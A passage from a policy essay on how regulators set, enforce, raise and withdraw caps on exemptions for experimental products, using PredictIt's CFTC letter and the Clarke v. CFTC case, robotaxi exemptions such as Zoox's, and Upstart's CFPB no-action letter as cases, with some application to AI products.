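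The obvious remedy is aggregation, or counting related contracts together. The CFTC already does this in ordinary futures markets, where a limit on a trader's position in wheat also covers economically equivalent swaps. For PredictIt, the staff could have limited each trader to $850 across all contracts that depended on the same election.

It is hard to decide which contracts count as related. A contract on who wins the Senate race in Georgia overlaps with one on which party controls the Senate, but it is not the same bet. A limit on each trader's total investment across the site would avoid that question, but it would also restrict people who spread small amounts over dozens of unrelated events, who may be the most informative traders.

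Caps on AI products have the same weakness. If a company may have 1,000 users for each product, it can sell one model as separate eviction, rent and repairs advisers and reach 3,000 people. All of them would be exposed to the same faults, so the regulator should cap the underlying model's total users.

### Staying just below a threshold

When a rule applies only above a certain size, many firms stay just below that size. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of firms of each size, leaving out sizes close to the threshold, and then compare the curve with the actual numbers. If firms are avoiding the rule, there will be more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

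In France, a firm with 50 employees has many duties that a firm with 49 does not, such as setting up a works council (a body that represents staff). *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found more than twice as many French firms with 49 employees as with 50. Firms that turn down profitable growth to stay at 49 show roughly how much they would pay to avoid the rules, and from this the paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

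They also estimated that the rules cost France 3.4% of its GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures depend heavily on their model of the economy, and the cluster of firms at 49 employees is much firmer evidence. However, later French research found signs that firms reported fewer employees than they had, so some of the cluster may not reflect their actual size.

Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found similar behaviour among listed American companies in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024). Many US disclosure and governance rules apply once a company's public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold such as $75 million. Companies bunched below several of these thresholds. The researchers estimated that the rules cost a typical listed company about 4% of its market value. A company can reduce its float without shrinking, for example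 if insiders buy more of the shares, so float is easier to manipulate than headcount.

Bunching below a cap is not always a problem. A regulator that allows an AI trial with 1,000 users wants the company to stop at 1,000, whereas French lawmakers never wanted firms to stay small. Bunching becomes a problem when a company manipulates the count or, as some Swiss financial companies have done, stays below the cap indefinitely to avoid needing a licence.

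Some thresholds instead tempt companies to reach them sooner. In Utah, an AI system for renewing prescriptions gets lighter supervision for a group of drugs after doctors have approved 250 prescriptions. A company could reach 250 sooner by seeking out easy cases, such as healthy young patients, and then handle the difficult ones with less supervision. The state could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of older patients and patients with several conditions. This would slow the trial, since the company would have to find those patients.

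Regulators can reduce bunching by adding duties gradually. A company might report monthly from 500 users, pay for an outside evaluation from 1,000 and need a full licence at 5,000. Each step then adds too little to be worth much effort to avoid, but gradual duties are harder to explain and enforce than a single limit. Regulators can also measure size over a whole year, so that a company can't qualify by shrinking briefly on the day it is measured, but the company then has to keep and submit continuous records.

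Bunching would be hard to detect among developers of frontier AI models. The French study covered many thousands of firms, but only a few companies train models near the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California and New York. If several models fell just below it, developers might be avoiding the law, or training might just require less computation than before. A regulator would need the companies' planning documents to tell the difference.

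### Splitting one activity

A company that cannot stay below a cap can divide its business. If an exemption allows 1,000 users per company, four subsidiaries can serve 4,000. The standard remedy is again to add up the totals, this time across companies with the same owner. California's frontier AI law combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates to determine whether the heaviest duties apply. French courts can treat several companies as a single "economic and social unit" when employees want a works council.

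Aggregation by ownership can catch companies that are not trying to get round a cap. In 2020, the US government offered pandemic loans to small businesses and often counted companies with the same controlling investor as one. Start-ups with 20 employees worried that they would not qualify because their investor also controlled other firms. A regulator can catch fewer such companies by counting only affiliates that offer a similar product, but then it has to judge which products are similar.

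Ownership may also be the wrong test for AI. Suppose ten unrelated start-ups use the same supplier's model, each to give legal advice to 1,000 tenants. No company has split itself up to avoid the cap, but a single fault in the model could still harm 10,000 people. Counting users per model would solve this, as it does for near-duplicate products. The start-ups would then have to share one cap, and the first few might fill it before the others opened. The regulator could reserve part of the cap for newcomers.

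A stricter option is an anti-splitting clause, which bans dividing an activity to escape a rule. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. Such a clause catches arrangements that an aggregation formula would miss, because it depends on the purpose of the split rather than on ownership.

Purpose is hard to prove, however, and officials may infer it from innocent behaviour. In 2013 the US tax authority seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, an Iowa restaurant owner who regularly made cash deposits of less than $10,000. The government did not accuse her of any other crime, and it dropped the case in 2014. If a regulator suspects splitting in an AI trial, it should therefore count the users together, ask the company to explain, and penalise it only if it has clearly lied.

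### Calling a test something else

A company can also avoid an exemption's conditions by denying that it needs the exemption. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. A permit holder must train its test drivers, show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages, and report crashes and every time a driver has to take over. But the requirement does not cover driver-assistance systems that a person must constantly supervise.

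In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under the state's definition, because an employee monitored them from behind the wheel. The state cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber later obtained a California permit. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. California's conditions might not have prevented that death, but the move shows that a state acting alone has little control over a company that can move its tests to a state whose rules it prefers.

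Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In October 2020 it began giving selected customers a test version of software it called Full Self-Driving, which could steer through city streets and turn at junctions. Tesla told California that the driver had to supervise the car at all times, so the software was driver assistance and customers did not need to be trained test drivers. State officials accepted this at first. In January 2022, when about 60,000 customers had the software, they told Tesla they were reconsidering, partly because of videos of dangerous driving.

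Tesla had a real legal argument, because engineers classify automated driving by what the manufacturer designs the system to do, and Tesla had designed this version for constant supervision. But this lets a company choose its own category. If two cars ran the same software on the same street, only the one whose maker called it autonomous would need a permit. Tesla was also using its customers' driving to improve software that it hoped would one day drive alone, and such improvement is much of the purpose of testing.

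A regulator could instead define a test by what happens on the road. It might require a permit whenever a company gives the public unfinished software that can handle most of a trip, and the company collects the results to develop a driverless version. But a broad definition would also cover ordinary improvements to lane-keeping and cruise control, and manufacturers might then delay safety updates while waiting for permits.

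Another approach is to apply the most useful duty to both categories. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving advanced driver assistance as well as automated driving, so a company cannot avoid reporting just by relabelling its system. The crash data can mislead, however, because some cars send crash reports to their maker automatically and others don't. The manufacturer with the best monitoring can therefore appear to have the most dangerous cars.

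An AI company can call medical advice "wellness information" or a public launch a "research preview". So regulators should ask what people use the product for and what happens if it is wrong. If tenants follow a system's advice in court, the system is giving legal advice, whatever the company calls it in the terms of service.

### Auditing the count

All these remedies depend on accurate information, most of which comes from the participant. Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a company earns $50 from each user and exceeds its cap by 10,000 users, gaining $500,000. If the regulator audits one company in ten each year and always finds the excess, the penalty has to be more than $5 million, which a start-up may not be able to pay. If the regulator audits half the companies, a penalty of just over $1 million is enough.

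More audits require more staff. The CFTC's staff complained in 2023 that PredictIt had taken up far more of their time than they had expected over almost nine years, and that this was not an appropriate use of taxpayers' money. They had assumed that an unregulated market would need almost no supervision. It would have been more realistic to estimate at the start what checking the terms would cost and charge the participant for it, with a discount for small universities and start-ups.

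Some checks take little work. PredictIt's computers recorded every trade, so the staff could have required a daily count of the traders and the largest investment in each contract. An AI company can likewise report its active users, and an auditor can occasionally compare the report with payment records or server logs. Software cannot easily determine whether professors are really overseeing a contractor or whether a new feature is still part of the agreed test, so auditors should spend most of their time on questions like these.

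## Deciding whether to raise a cap

A participant that nears its cap often asks for a higher one and gives several reasons at once. Suppose the company that sells AI legal advice to tenants has permission for 1,530 users and asks for 15,000. It may argue that the trial went well, that the small sample makes the results unreliable, and that it cannot cover its costs with only 1,530 users.

The regulator should judge these arguments separately, because they need different evidence. A good safety record can justify exposing more people if the trial was large enough to reveal the harm in question. If the company argues that the cap is spoiling the data, it should show how, and whether a smaller change would fix the problem. A need for revenue is not evidence that the next 13,470 tenants would be safe, though it is a reason to apply for an ordinary licence or to ask lawmakers to change the rule.

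### PredictIt's new limits

In July 2025, almost three years after trying to close PredictIt, CFTC staff loosened its terms. They removed the limit of 5,000 traders per contract and raised the limit on each trader's investment in a contract from $850 to $3,500, the most an individual may give a federal candidate per election. The investment limit will rise with the contribution limit, which the Federal Election Commission adjusts for inflation every two years.

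CFTC staff removed PredictIt's limit on traders per contract to improve the data. PredictIt's lawyer had told them that academics thought the limit distorted prices. Idle traders took up places, so newcomers could not enter some popular contracts. In the amended letter, the staff accepted that these contracts then became illiquid, so traders struggled to find anyone to trade with at a fair price.

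Suppose a candidate's shares cost 60 cents and a strong debate makes them worth 70. In an open market, people who notice will buy until the price is close to 70 cents. In a full contract, newcomers and existing traders who have reached their own limit cannot buy. The price might stop at 63 cents, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the debate had barely mattered.

The argument is plausible, but it does not require removing the limit. The staff could have counted only people who had traded in the past month, or raised the limit to 20,000. They discussed neither option in the letter and cited no measurements of how far prices in full contracts had strayed.

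The staff cited liquidity and inflation as reasons for the higher stakes. Adjusting for inflation alone would have raised the $850 cap to only about $1,150. The contribution limit is convenient because, unlike the $500 limit in Iowa, it stays up to date. But Congress created the contribution limit to restrict donors' influence over candidates, not to protect traders or produce good data.

The investment limit applies to each trader and does not restrict the total, although the staff were satisfied that it would keep the market small. Under the old terms, one contract could hold at most $4.25 million. If the 80,000 traders PredictIt had in 2022 all invested the new maximum in one contract, it would hold $280 million. That is very unlikely, but the staff's 2014 reasoning that the market could not compromise elections relied on its small size. The staff should have replaced the limit on the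 number of traders with a limit on total stakes.

The new terms also helped to end a lawsuit. PredictIt (2025) announced that the CFTC had amended the letter as part of resolving a nearly three-year dispute over the agency's attempt to close the market. *PredictIt Gets CFTC Deal, Polymarket DOJ Probe Dropped* (O'Boyle, 2025) reported that PredictIt called the change a "relaunch" and promised many more markets. The data, the settlement and PredictIt's business interests were all reasons to raise the limits, so an outsider cannot tell how much the data mattered.

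Aristotle, the company that runs PredictIt day to day, had meanwhile been seeking a full licence since late 2021. In September 2025 the CFTC licensed it to operate an exchange and a clearinghouse, which processes trades, according to Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025). Aristotle (2025) promised a new exchange with "deeper liquidity, and broader participation". Bloomberg Government's *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange* (2026) reported that Aristotle sold the licensed companies to Underdog, a fantasy sports firm, in March 2026 but kept control of PredictIt. PredictIt therefore appears to have stayed under the exemption. A full licence is the better route for an operator that wants its market to grow without limit, because the market then has to follow the ordinary rules.

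### Were capped markets more accurate?

Results from the 2024 election seem at first to favour caps. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on four platforms during the last five weeks of the campaign. PredictIt still had its old limits, while Kalshi, a licensed American exchange, and Polymarket, which had no CFTC licence, allowed much larger bets. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. According to a later version of the paper, these figures use prices from the eve of election night.

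Part of the gap came from what people were betting on. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. Suppose two equally good platforms each correctly predict 95% of election winners and 60% of niche events. If election winners make up 90% of the markets on one platform and only 20% on the other, the first will score 91.5% and the second 67%.

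*The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), an article on the political science site Good Authority, reports that PredictIt remained more accurate after Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, while Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly. This does not show that caps make markets accurate, because PredictIt also had different fees, traders and question writers, any of which could have mattered. The figures also come from a single election, in which many results depended on the same national swing.

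Evidence from prediction markets counts against the simple claim that more trading produces better forecasts. After accounting for the type of event, Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate. The prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract should add up to $1, but Good Authority noted that they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election.

After the 2026 midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket both reported that the market favourite had won 98% of races, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). Most American races are not close, so anyone who picked the party that usually wins each seat would also have scored well. The figure also leaves out niche events, which are harder to predict than races. It therefore does not show that markets with high limits have overtaken PredictIt.

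CFTC staff could have tested the academics' complaint. For the midterms, they could have removed the trader limit from a randomly chosen half of PredictIt's contracts and kept it on the rest. If prices in the unlimited contracts had been clearly better, the staff would have had good evidence for removing the limit everywhere.

### Cars without steering wheels

American safety standards require cars to have equipment that a driverless car may not need, such as mirrors, windscreen wipers and a brake pedal. A manufacturer that wants to leave this equipment out can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. The types of exemption that makers of driverless cars use last up to two years, can be renewed, and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

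One ground for an exemption is that it would make a new safety feature easier to develop or test. MEMA (2026), a trade group for vehicle suppliers, described this ground in its comments on the application from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Another ground is that a standard prevents the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA exempted Zoox on this second ground, which does not require any research.

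| Company | Vehicle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Small, slow delivery vehicle with no seats | NHTSA granted an exemption in 2020 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years |
| Cruise | Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel | Cruise and its owner, GM, applied in 2022, but GM abandoned the vehicle in 2024 |
| Zoox | Robotaxi with two rows of inward-facing seats | NHTSA allowed demonstrations in 2025 and commercial use in July 2026 |
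| Tesla | Cybercab, which lacks human controls | Tesla had begun production by July 2026 without saying how it would get approval |

Zoox had certified that its vehicle met all the federal standards, but NHTSA had doubted this since 2022. When NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption, it also closed its investigation into the certification, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any claims that the vehicle met the standards, according to Just Auto.

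The commercial exemption runs until 31 July 2028. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* lifts parts of eight standards. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported the main conditions. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and must publish maps of where it operates. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

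NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as Zoox's driving technology "matures". This lets the agency control what the cars do separately from how many there are. But maturity is a vague test unless the authorisations state measurable results. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) also raised the worry that oversight designed to evolve with one company's technology could favour that company. Publishing the required results, and letting any manufacturer qualify by meeting them, would help with both problems.

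Zoox does not need a higher cap yet. It had 105 vehicles when it recalled its entire fleet for a software update in July 2026, and that fleet could grow more than twentyfold before reaching its first-year limit.

The cap also has little to do with the main danger, the driving software. A company that puts the same software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no exemption, so the cap does not apply. Waymo built its robotaxi service on such cars. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment performed better than the standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system worked properly. He expects the first federal standards for such systems by the end of the Trump administration.

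### Proposals to raise the 2,500 limit

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit on exempt vehicles to 25,000 per manufacturer in the first year and eventually to 100,000 a year. The limit would have risen with time rather than with evidence that the cars were safe. The Senate did not pass the bill.

Two bills in the current Congress would change the rules for driverless cars. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would make "significant reforms" to the exemption process, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce staff memo *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reported that a draft from the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would raise the cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and let exemptions last five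 years. A manufacturer could build 450,000 vehicles under one such exemption, compared with 5,000 now.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would instead require each manufacturer to maintain a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that its vehicles are safe. It would also allow companies to remove manual controls. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it.

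In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the full committee would agree on legislation for driverless cars generally. A separate bill with rules for commercial vehicles had advanced in another committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, shows the SELF DRIVE Act still in committee. The 2,500 limit applied when NHTSA exempted Zoox in July, and Congress does not appear to have changed it since.

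Supporters of raising a cap argue that delay leads to preventable deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* cites the Chamber's own estimate that driverless cars could prevent 1,442,000 accidents and 12,000 deaths a year. But the estimate is for "widespread and safe deployment", so it assumes the cars are safe, which a trial is supposed to test. Actual driving provides better evidence. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found Waymo's cars to be much safer than human drivers. That is a strong argument for Waymo, but it may not apply to Zoox and Tesla, which use different software.

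Critics want more proof before companies expand. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety in January, objected that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial use without even minimal federal safety evaluation. He also said it required less crash reporting than NHTSA already required. If he was right about the reporting, the bill would have allowed more cars but left regulators with less crash data for deciding whether to allow even more.

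NHTSA has found problems too. In July, Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Robotaxis have also driven around stopped school buses and frozen at busy junctions. After Morrison's letter, Zoox recalled its cars because they might not detect heavy smoke.

Both sides can be right, because a fleet may injure fewer people per mile and still delay ambulances, and crash statistics do not include those delays. Some of these problems may also grow faster than the fleet. One stalled car is a nuisance, but many stalling at once, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, can jam part of a city, and a trial with 105 cars is too small to reveal this.

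The need for data is a stronger reason to raise the cap for driverless cars than it was for PredictIt, because it takes so long to learn from a small fleet whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose driverless taxis are half as deadly as human drivers. They would probably have to drive about a billion miles before anyone could tell from deaths alone that they were safer. At 50,000 miles per taxi each year, that would take a fleet of 2,500 eight years, a fleet of 10,000 two years, and a fleet of 90,000 less than three months. Research could therefore justify a fleet of 10,000 once a company had 2,500 taxis running and a good injury record. Starting with 90,000 would give an answer sooner, but it would expose the public to the full risk before anyone knew whether the taxis were safer.

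NHTSA may make the cap irrelevant by changing the standards. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, and Reason reported plans to remove or update other requirements, including those for wipers and mirrors. A car that met the revised standards would need no exemption, so its manufacturer could build any number. Dropping the pedal makes sense, since nobody in the car would use it. But the conditions that come with an exemption, such as Zoox's authorisations, would also no longer apply. NHTSA should put rules for the driving software in place before it changes the standards.

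### Medical devices for rare conditions

In December 2016, Congress raised the cap on the US exemption for humanitarian medical devices. A company normally has to show that a high-risk device works before selling it. Since 1990, Congress has allowed an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions, because sales to so few patients may not cover the cost of a full trial. The company must still show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefits outweigh its risks. The exemption originally covered conditions affecting fewer than 4,000 Americans a year, and the new cap is 8,000.

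Congress raised the limit mainly because a condition with 5,000 patients a year is also a small market, not because it had found the earlier devices safe enough for more people. Since then, the FDA has still approved at most a handful of these devices a year, so the old limit was probably not the main obstacle.

An earlier case shows why a bigger cap does not always produce better evidence. In 2005 the FDA approved the Wingspan stent, which holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, under this exception. Researchers then compared it with intensive treatment using drugs and lifestyle changes. In results published in 2011, 14.7% of the stent patients had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of the others. The FDA restricted the stent's use in 2012. The trial had only 451 patients, so the problem had been the lack of a proper comparison before doctors began using the device, not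 a shortage of patients.

### How to widen a cap

The regulator should state at the start which results would justify a larger trial, as Utah did with the pass marks for its newer health pilots. For robotaxis, these might include staying below a maximum rate of injury crashes over a minimum number of miles, and passing a test of how the cars respond to fire engines. If the regulator chooses the requirements after seeing the results, the participant will press for ones it has already met. A participant that expects the cap to distort its data should also say in advance how it will measure the distortion.

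Someone independent of the participant should then check the results and whether the research needs the requested size. For PredictIt, CFTC staff heard academics' views from the market's own lawyer. A reviewer could have asked the academics directly and compared prices in contracts that had reached their cap with prices elsewhere.

The rule of three can help the regulator decide how big the next step should be. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, the harm rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many cases, the expected number of harms could therefore be as high as

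k × n × 3/n = 3k

The size of the first stage cancels out, so only the size of the increase matters.

| Increase in cases | Expected harms that a clean record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 |
| 4 times | 12 |
| 10 times | 30 |
| 36 times | 108 |

Raising a cap from 2,500 cars to 90,000 allows a fleet 36 times as large. If 2,500 taxis drove for a year without killing anyone, a fleet of 90,000 could still be expected to kill as many as 108 people in the next year. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over the same distance. Close monitoring would let the regulator stop the trial well before 108 deaths, but a smaller increase would put fewer people at risk in the meantime. The formula also assumes that the larger trial is like the smaller one, so it does not cover failures that appear only in a large fleet.

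The regulator should allow one kind of expansion at a time. If a company doubles its fleet, enters a snowy city and replaces its software in the same month, nobody will know which change caused a rise in crashes. This limit will frustrate companies that could safely do two of these things together, but they can make the second change as soon as the results of the first are available.

The larger cap should expire after a fixed period unless the regulator renews it, and the old cap should then apply again. Before expanding, the participant should show how it would return to its old size. A robotaxi company can park most of its cars within hours, but a clinic that has moved 10,000 patients to an AI system needs enough doctors to take them back. If returning to its old size would bankrupt a company, the regulator should refuse the increase until the company has the money or staff to scale back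 and stay solvent.

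## Suspending or withdrawing an exemption

Under their written terms, many exemptions can be ended at any time. CFTC staff kept the power to terminate PredictIt's letter at their discretion, and either side can end Utah's agreement with Doctronic for any reason.

People come to rely on an exemption. Traders buy contracts that pay out in two years, patients stop seeing the doctor who used to renew their prescriptions, and investors put money into the company. They suffer much of the harm from a sudden closure, even though most of them have broken no rule.

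A regulator may also have tolerated the breaches for years. In February 2018, CFTC staff circulated a 51-page list of every market then open on PredictIt, according to Nightingale and Barker, the university's lawyers. The list included questions on how often politicians would tweet, but the lawyers wrote that staff raised no fundamental concerns at that stage. A regulator can still stop a practice it has watched for years, but it will struggle to explain why the matter has become urgent.

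### Six months to close PredictIt

On 8 June 2022, CFTC staff met with the university, told it they planned to withdraw its letter, and gave three reasons. The written decision, *Withdrawal of CFTC Letter No. 14-130* (McGonagle, 2022), followed on 4 August. It listed the letter's nine terms and stated that the university had not complied with them, but did not identify any specific breach. CFTC staff rarely revoke this kind of relief, according to *CFTC Staff Pull Longstanding No-Action Relief for Event Market PredictIT* (2022), a note by the law firm Willkie.

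McGonagle, who headed the division that had issued the letter, told the university to close the remaining contracts by 15 February 2023. But this deadline applied only to contracts that complied with the letter's terms, and he had not identified the ones that didn't. Traders therefore could not tell whether a particular contract could stay open for another six months or had to close immediately.

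Contracts on the 2022 midterms could finish in that time, but those on the 2024 presidential election could not. Before the withdrawal, a trader who had paid $300 for 1,000 shares in a presidential candidate would receive $1,000 if the candidate won. Afterwards, the shares' value seemed to depend on their price on a day in February 2023, 21 months before the election.

According to *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint*, some traders withdrew their money and others began betting on what the public would believe on the closing date. One plaintiff, a statistician, sold most of his 2024 positions. The prices therefore became less useful to researchers while the market was still open.

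Powell (2022) reported that month that PredictIt had stopped adding markets and would honour withdrawals, but was still accepting deposits and new customers even though CFTC staff had just told the university to close it.

### Clarke v. CFTC

Aristotle, PredictIt's contractor, sued in September 2022 along with traders and academics. The university did not join them. They appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, before the trial judge had ruled on their request for a temporary order. The appeals court blocked the closure on 26 January 2023, 20 days before the deadline.

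In March, after the appeal judges had heard the case, the staff replaced McGonagle's letter with a longer one that set out their reasons. In July, the court ruled two to one against the CFTC.

In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Duncan (2023) first had to decide whether a court could review the withdrawal. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence to include any "form of permission". Duncan concluded that the letter was a licence because the university had requested it to get permission for an unregistered market before spending heavily on that market.

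Courts normally review only an agency's final decisions. The CFTC argued that its staff merely advise the commissioners, who can sue a market with or without a letter. Duncan answered that nobody within the agency could hear an appeal against the withdrawal, and that the withdrawal had legal consequences because the CFTC's own regulation allows the recipient to "rely" on a letter.

The CFTC also compared the withdrawal to a prosecutor's choice of whom to charge, which courts usually do not review. Duncan rejected the comparison because the plaintiffs were challenging how the CFTC had withdrawn a permission, rather than asking the court to decide whether it should prosecute anyone.

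An agency must give reasons for its decisions, and McGonagle gave none. He did not explain why the contracts had to close by February or why a milder step would not be enough. Duncan called this "the epitome of arbitrary and capricious action".

Duncan held that the March letter could not justify the decision, because it violated the court's January order and because an agency cannot decide first and explain later. He also faulted the explanation itself. The staff had given the university a chance to object but not to correct the breaches, although the law normally requires an agency to offer a chance to correct them before it withdraws a licence. They had also refused to let existing contracts run until the 2024 elections, on the grounds that past breaches suggested future ones and that checking compliance would take too much staff time, but they had not estimated how much time it would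 take.

Judge James Ho agreed with the result but was more cautious. He acknowledged that the plaintiffs' theory conflicted with the precedents of other appeals courts, and that he knew of no appeals court that had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as a final decision. But he considered the question close, and thought that was enough at this early stage.

Judge James Graves dissented because, in his view, permission means formal consent, and the staff had only stated what they would recommend. The letter did not bind the commissioners, and under its terms changed facts could make it void.

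Graves's reading fits the letter's wording better, but Duncan's fits how the letter worked in practice. The CFTC assured the court that PredictIt was free to continue without a letter, yet CFTC staff had given the university a date for closing every contract. It is reasonable to expect an agency that gives such instructions to explain them.

### How the case ended

The case ended in July 2025 with the settlement that loosened PredictIt's terms, and the trial court entered a final judgment on 22 July. According to PredictIt, the winning side, the judgment declared the earlier attempts to close the market invalid and barred the CFTC from trying again on the basis of the market's current structure and features. Because the case settled, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested trial would have ended.

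PredictIt kept trading during almost three years in court and ended up with higher limits than before. New leadership at the CFTC probably contributed, since PredictIt thanked the acting chair, Caroline Pham, for her support. The market might have closed by early 2025 if CFTC staff had put their reasons in writing in 2022, barred new contracts and let the old ones finish.

The silence about reasons also encouraged suspicion. In January 2025 the plaintiffs alleged that the staff's stated reasons were a pretext, and that PredictIt had become a political problem because other institutions cited it when asking to offer similar contracts. The parties settled before that claim went to trial.

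The amended letter that CFTC staff issued as their part of the settlement requires PredictIt's new non-profit operator to answer all staff requests for proof of compliance. But it doesn't list the breaches that would end the permission or include a plan for closing the market, so a future withdrawal could lead to the same dispute.

### Fairer treatment or fewer letters

The ruling can be read as a victory for participants. Todd, Morrissey and Valle (2023) argued in *5th Circ. Ruling Will Spur Challenges To No-Action Letters* that a no-action letter is worth little if an agency can revoke it without explanation and nobody can appeal. They are lawyers at a firm that represents companies against regulators, but their point is fair, because a university that might suddenly lose its market has less reason to build a good one.

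They overstated it, though. For decades before *Clarke*, most courts treated no-action letters as informal advice, but companies still valued them, partly because agencies seldom withdrew them.

The ruling may instead lead agencies to issue fewer letters. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* predicted that some agencies would end their programmes, while others would write shorter letters or make recipients acknowledge that they rely on the letters at their own risk. The article called the ruling a one-way ratchet because staff could easily grant a letter, but only the whole agency could rescind it, through a formal procedure.

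That goes further than the judgment. Duncan required reasons, attention to the people who had relied on the letter, and a chance for the recipient to comply, but not a vote of the commissioners or a public consultation. This is a modest burden for a regulator that has kept good records. It is heavier for one that issues hundreds of letters and rarely checks on them, and such a regulator may well become more reluctant to issue them.

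There is little sign of that yet. CFTC staff have continued to issue no-action letters, although under leaders who favour them. The ruling binds only the federal courts in three states, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover state agencies such as Utah's AI office.

A letter with a fixed end date needs no withdrawal once it expires, but it may not expire on that date. Under the same Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence does not expire until the agency has decided. If a no-action letter is a licence, a two-year trial could continue indefinitely if the regulator ignores a timely renewal request.

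### Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an online lending company whose AI model estimates whether borrowers will repay, using information such as their education, work history and credit record. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending in the United States, issued its first no-action letter, which went to Upstart. The letter covered possible enforcement over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart had to report its results.

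In August 2019, the Bureau published some results from a comparison Upstart had run itself between its model and a traditional lending model. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. If a traditional lender would have approved 100 people at an average rate of 20%, Upstart's model would have approved 127 at 16.8%. The Bureau also saw no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis.

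In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit group, published its own test, in which it requested quotes for applicants who were identical except for their university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A handful of made-up applicants cannot show how the model treated Black borrowers in general, but the result was worrying enough to justify a proper study.

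The Bureau renewed the letter that November. Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks later, giving the company an initial market value of $1.88 billion, according to CFPB (2025). In 2021 Upstart arranged 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, a number the Bureau had not capped. The Bureau later wrote that outside observers seemed to have taken the letter as proof that the model was lawful.

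Upstart had meanwhile agreed to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine the model. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates that disadvantaged Black applicants.

That can be true even if the 2019 figures were right. If a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and a new one approves 52% and 36%, both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 16. A gap does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because a lender may be able to show that its model predicts repayment and that no fairer model would do so as well. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to test this, and the monitoring ended with the question unresolved.

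The Bureau terminated the letter on 8 June 2022 because Upstart asked to leave the arrangement. Upstart wanted to change its model substantially and had asked the Bureau to modify the letter, as the letter's terms required, but the Bureau did not have enough time to review the changes.

Upstart went on lending, because the letter had reduced a legal risk but was not needed to make loans. The Bureau therefore had little leverage over the company, and it stopped receiving the reports the letter required just as the model was changing. An exemption should require a departing participant to hand over its remaining data and explain the new version of its model.

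A faster review would also have helped. The Bureau could have agreed with Upstart beforehand that small updates needed only a notice, while major ones needed approval within a fixed period. During that period, the company could have kept lending with the old model and run the new one in the background to collect data for the review. However, borrowers would have waited longer for any improvement.

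### The Bureau's policy now

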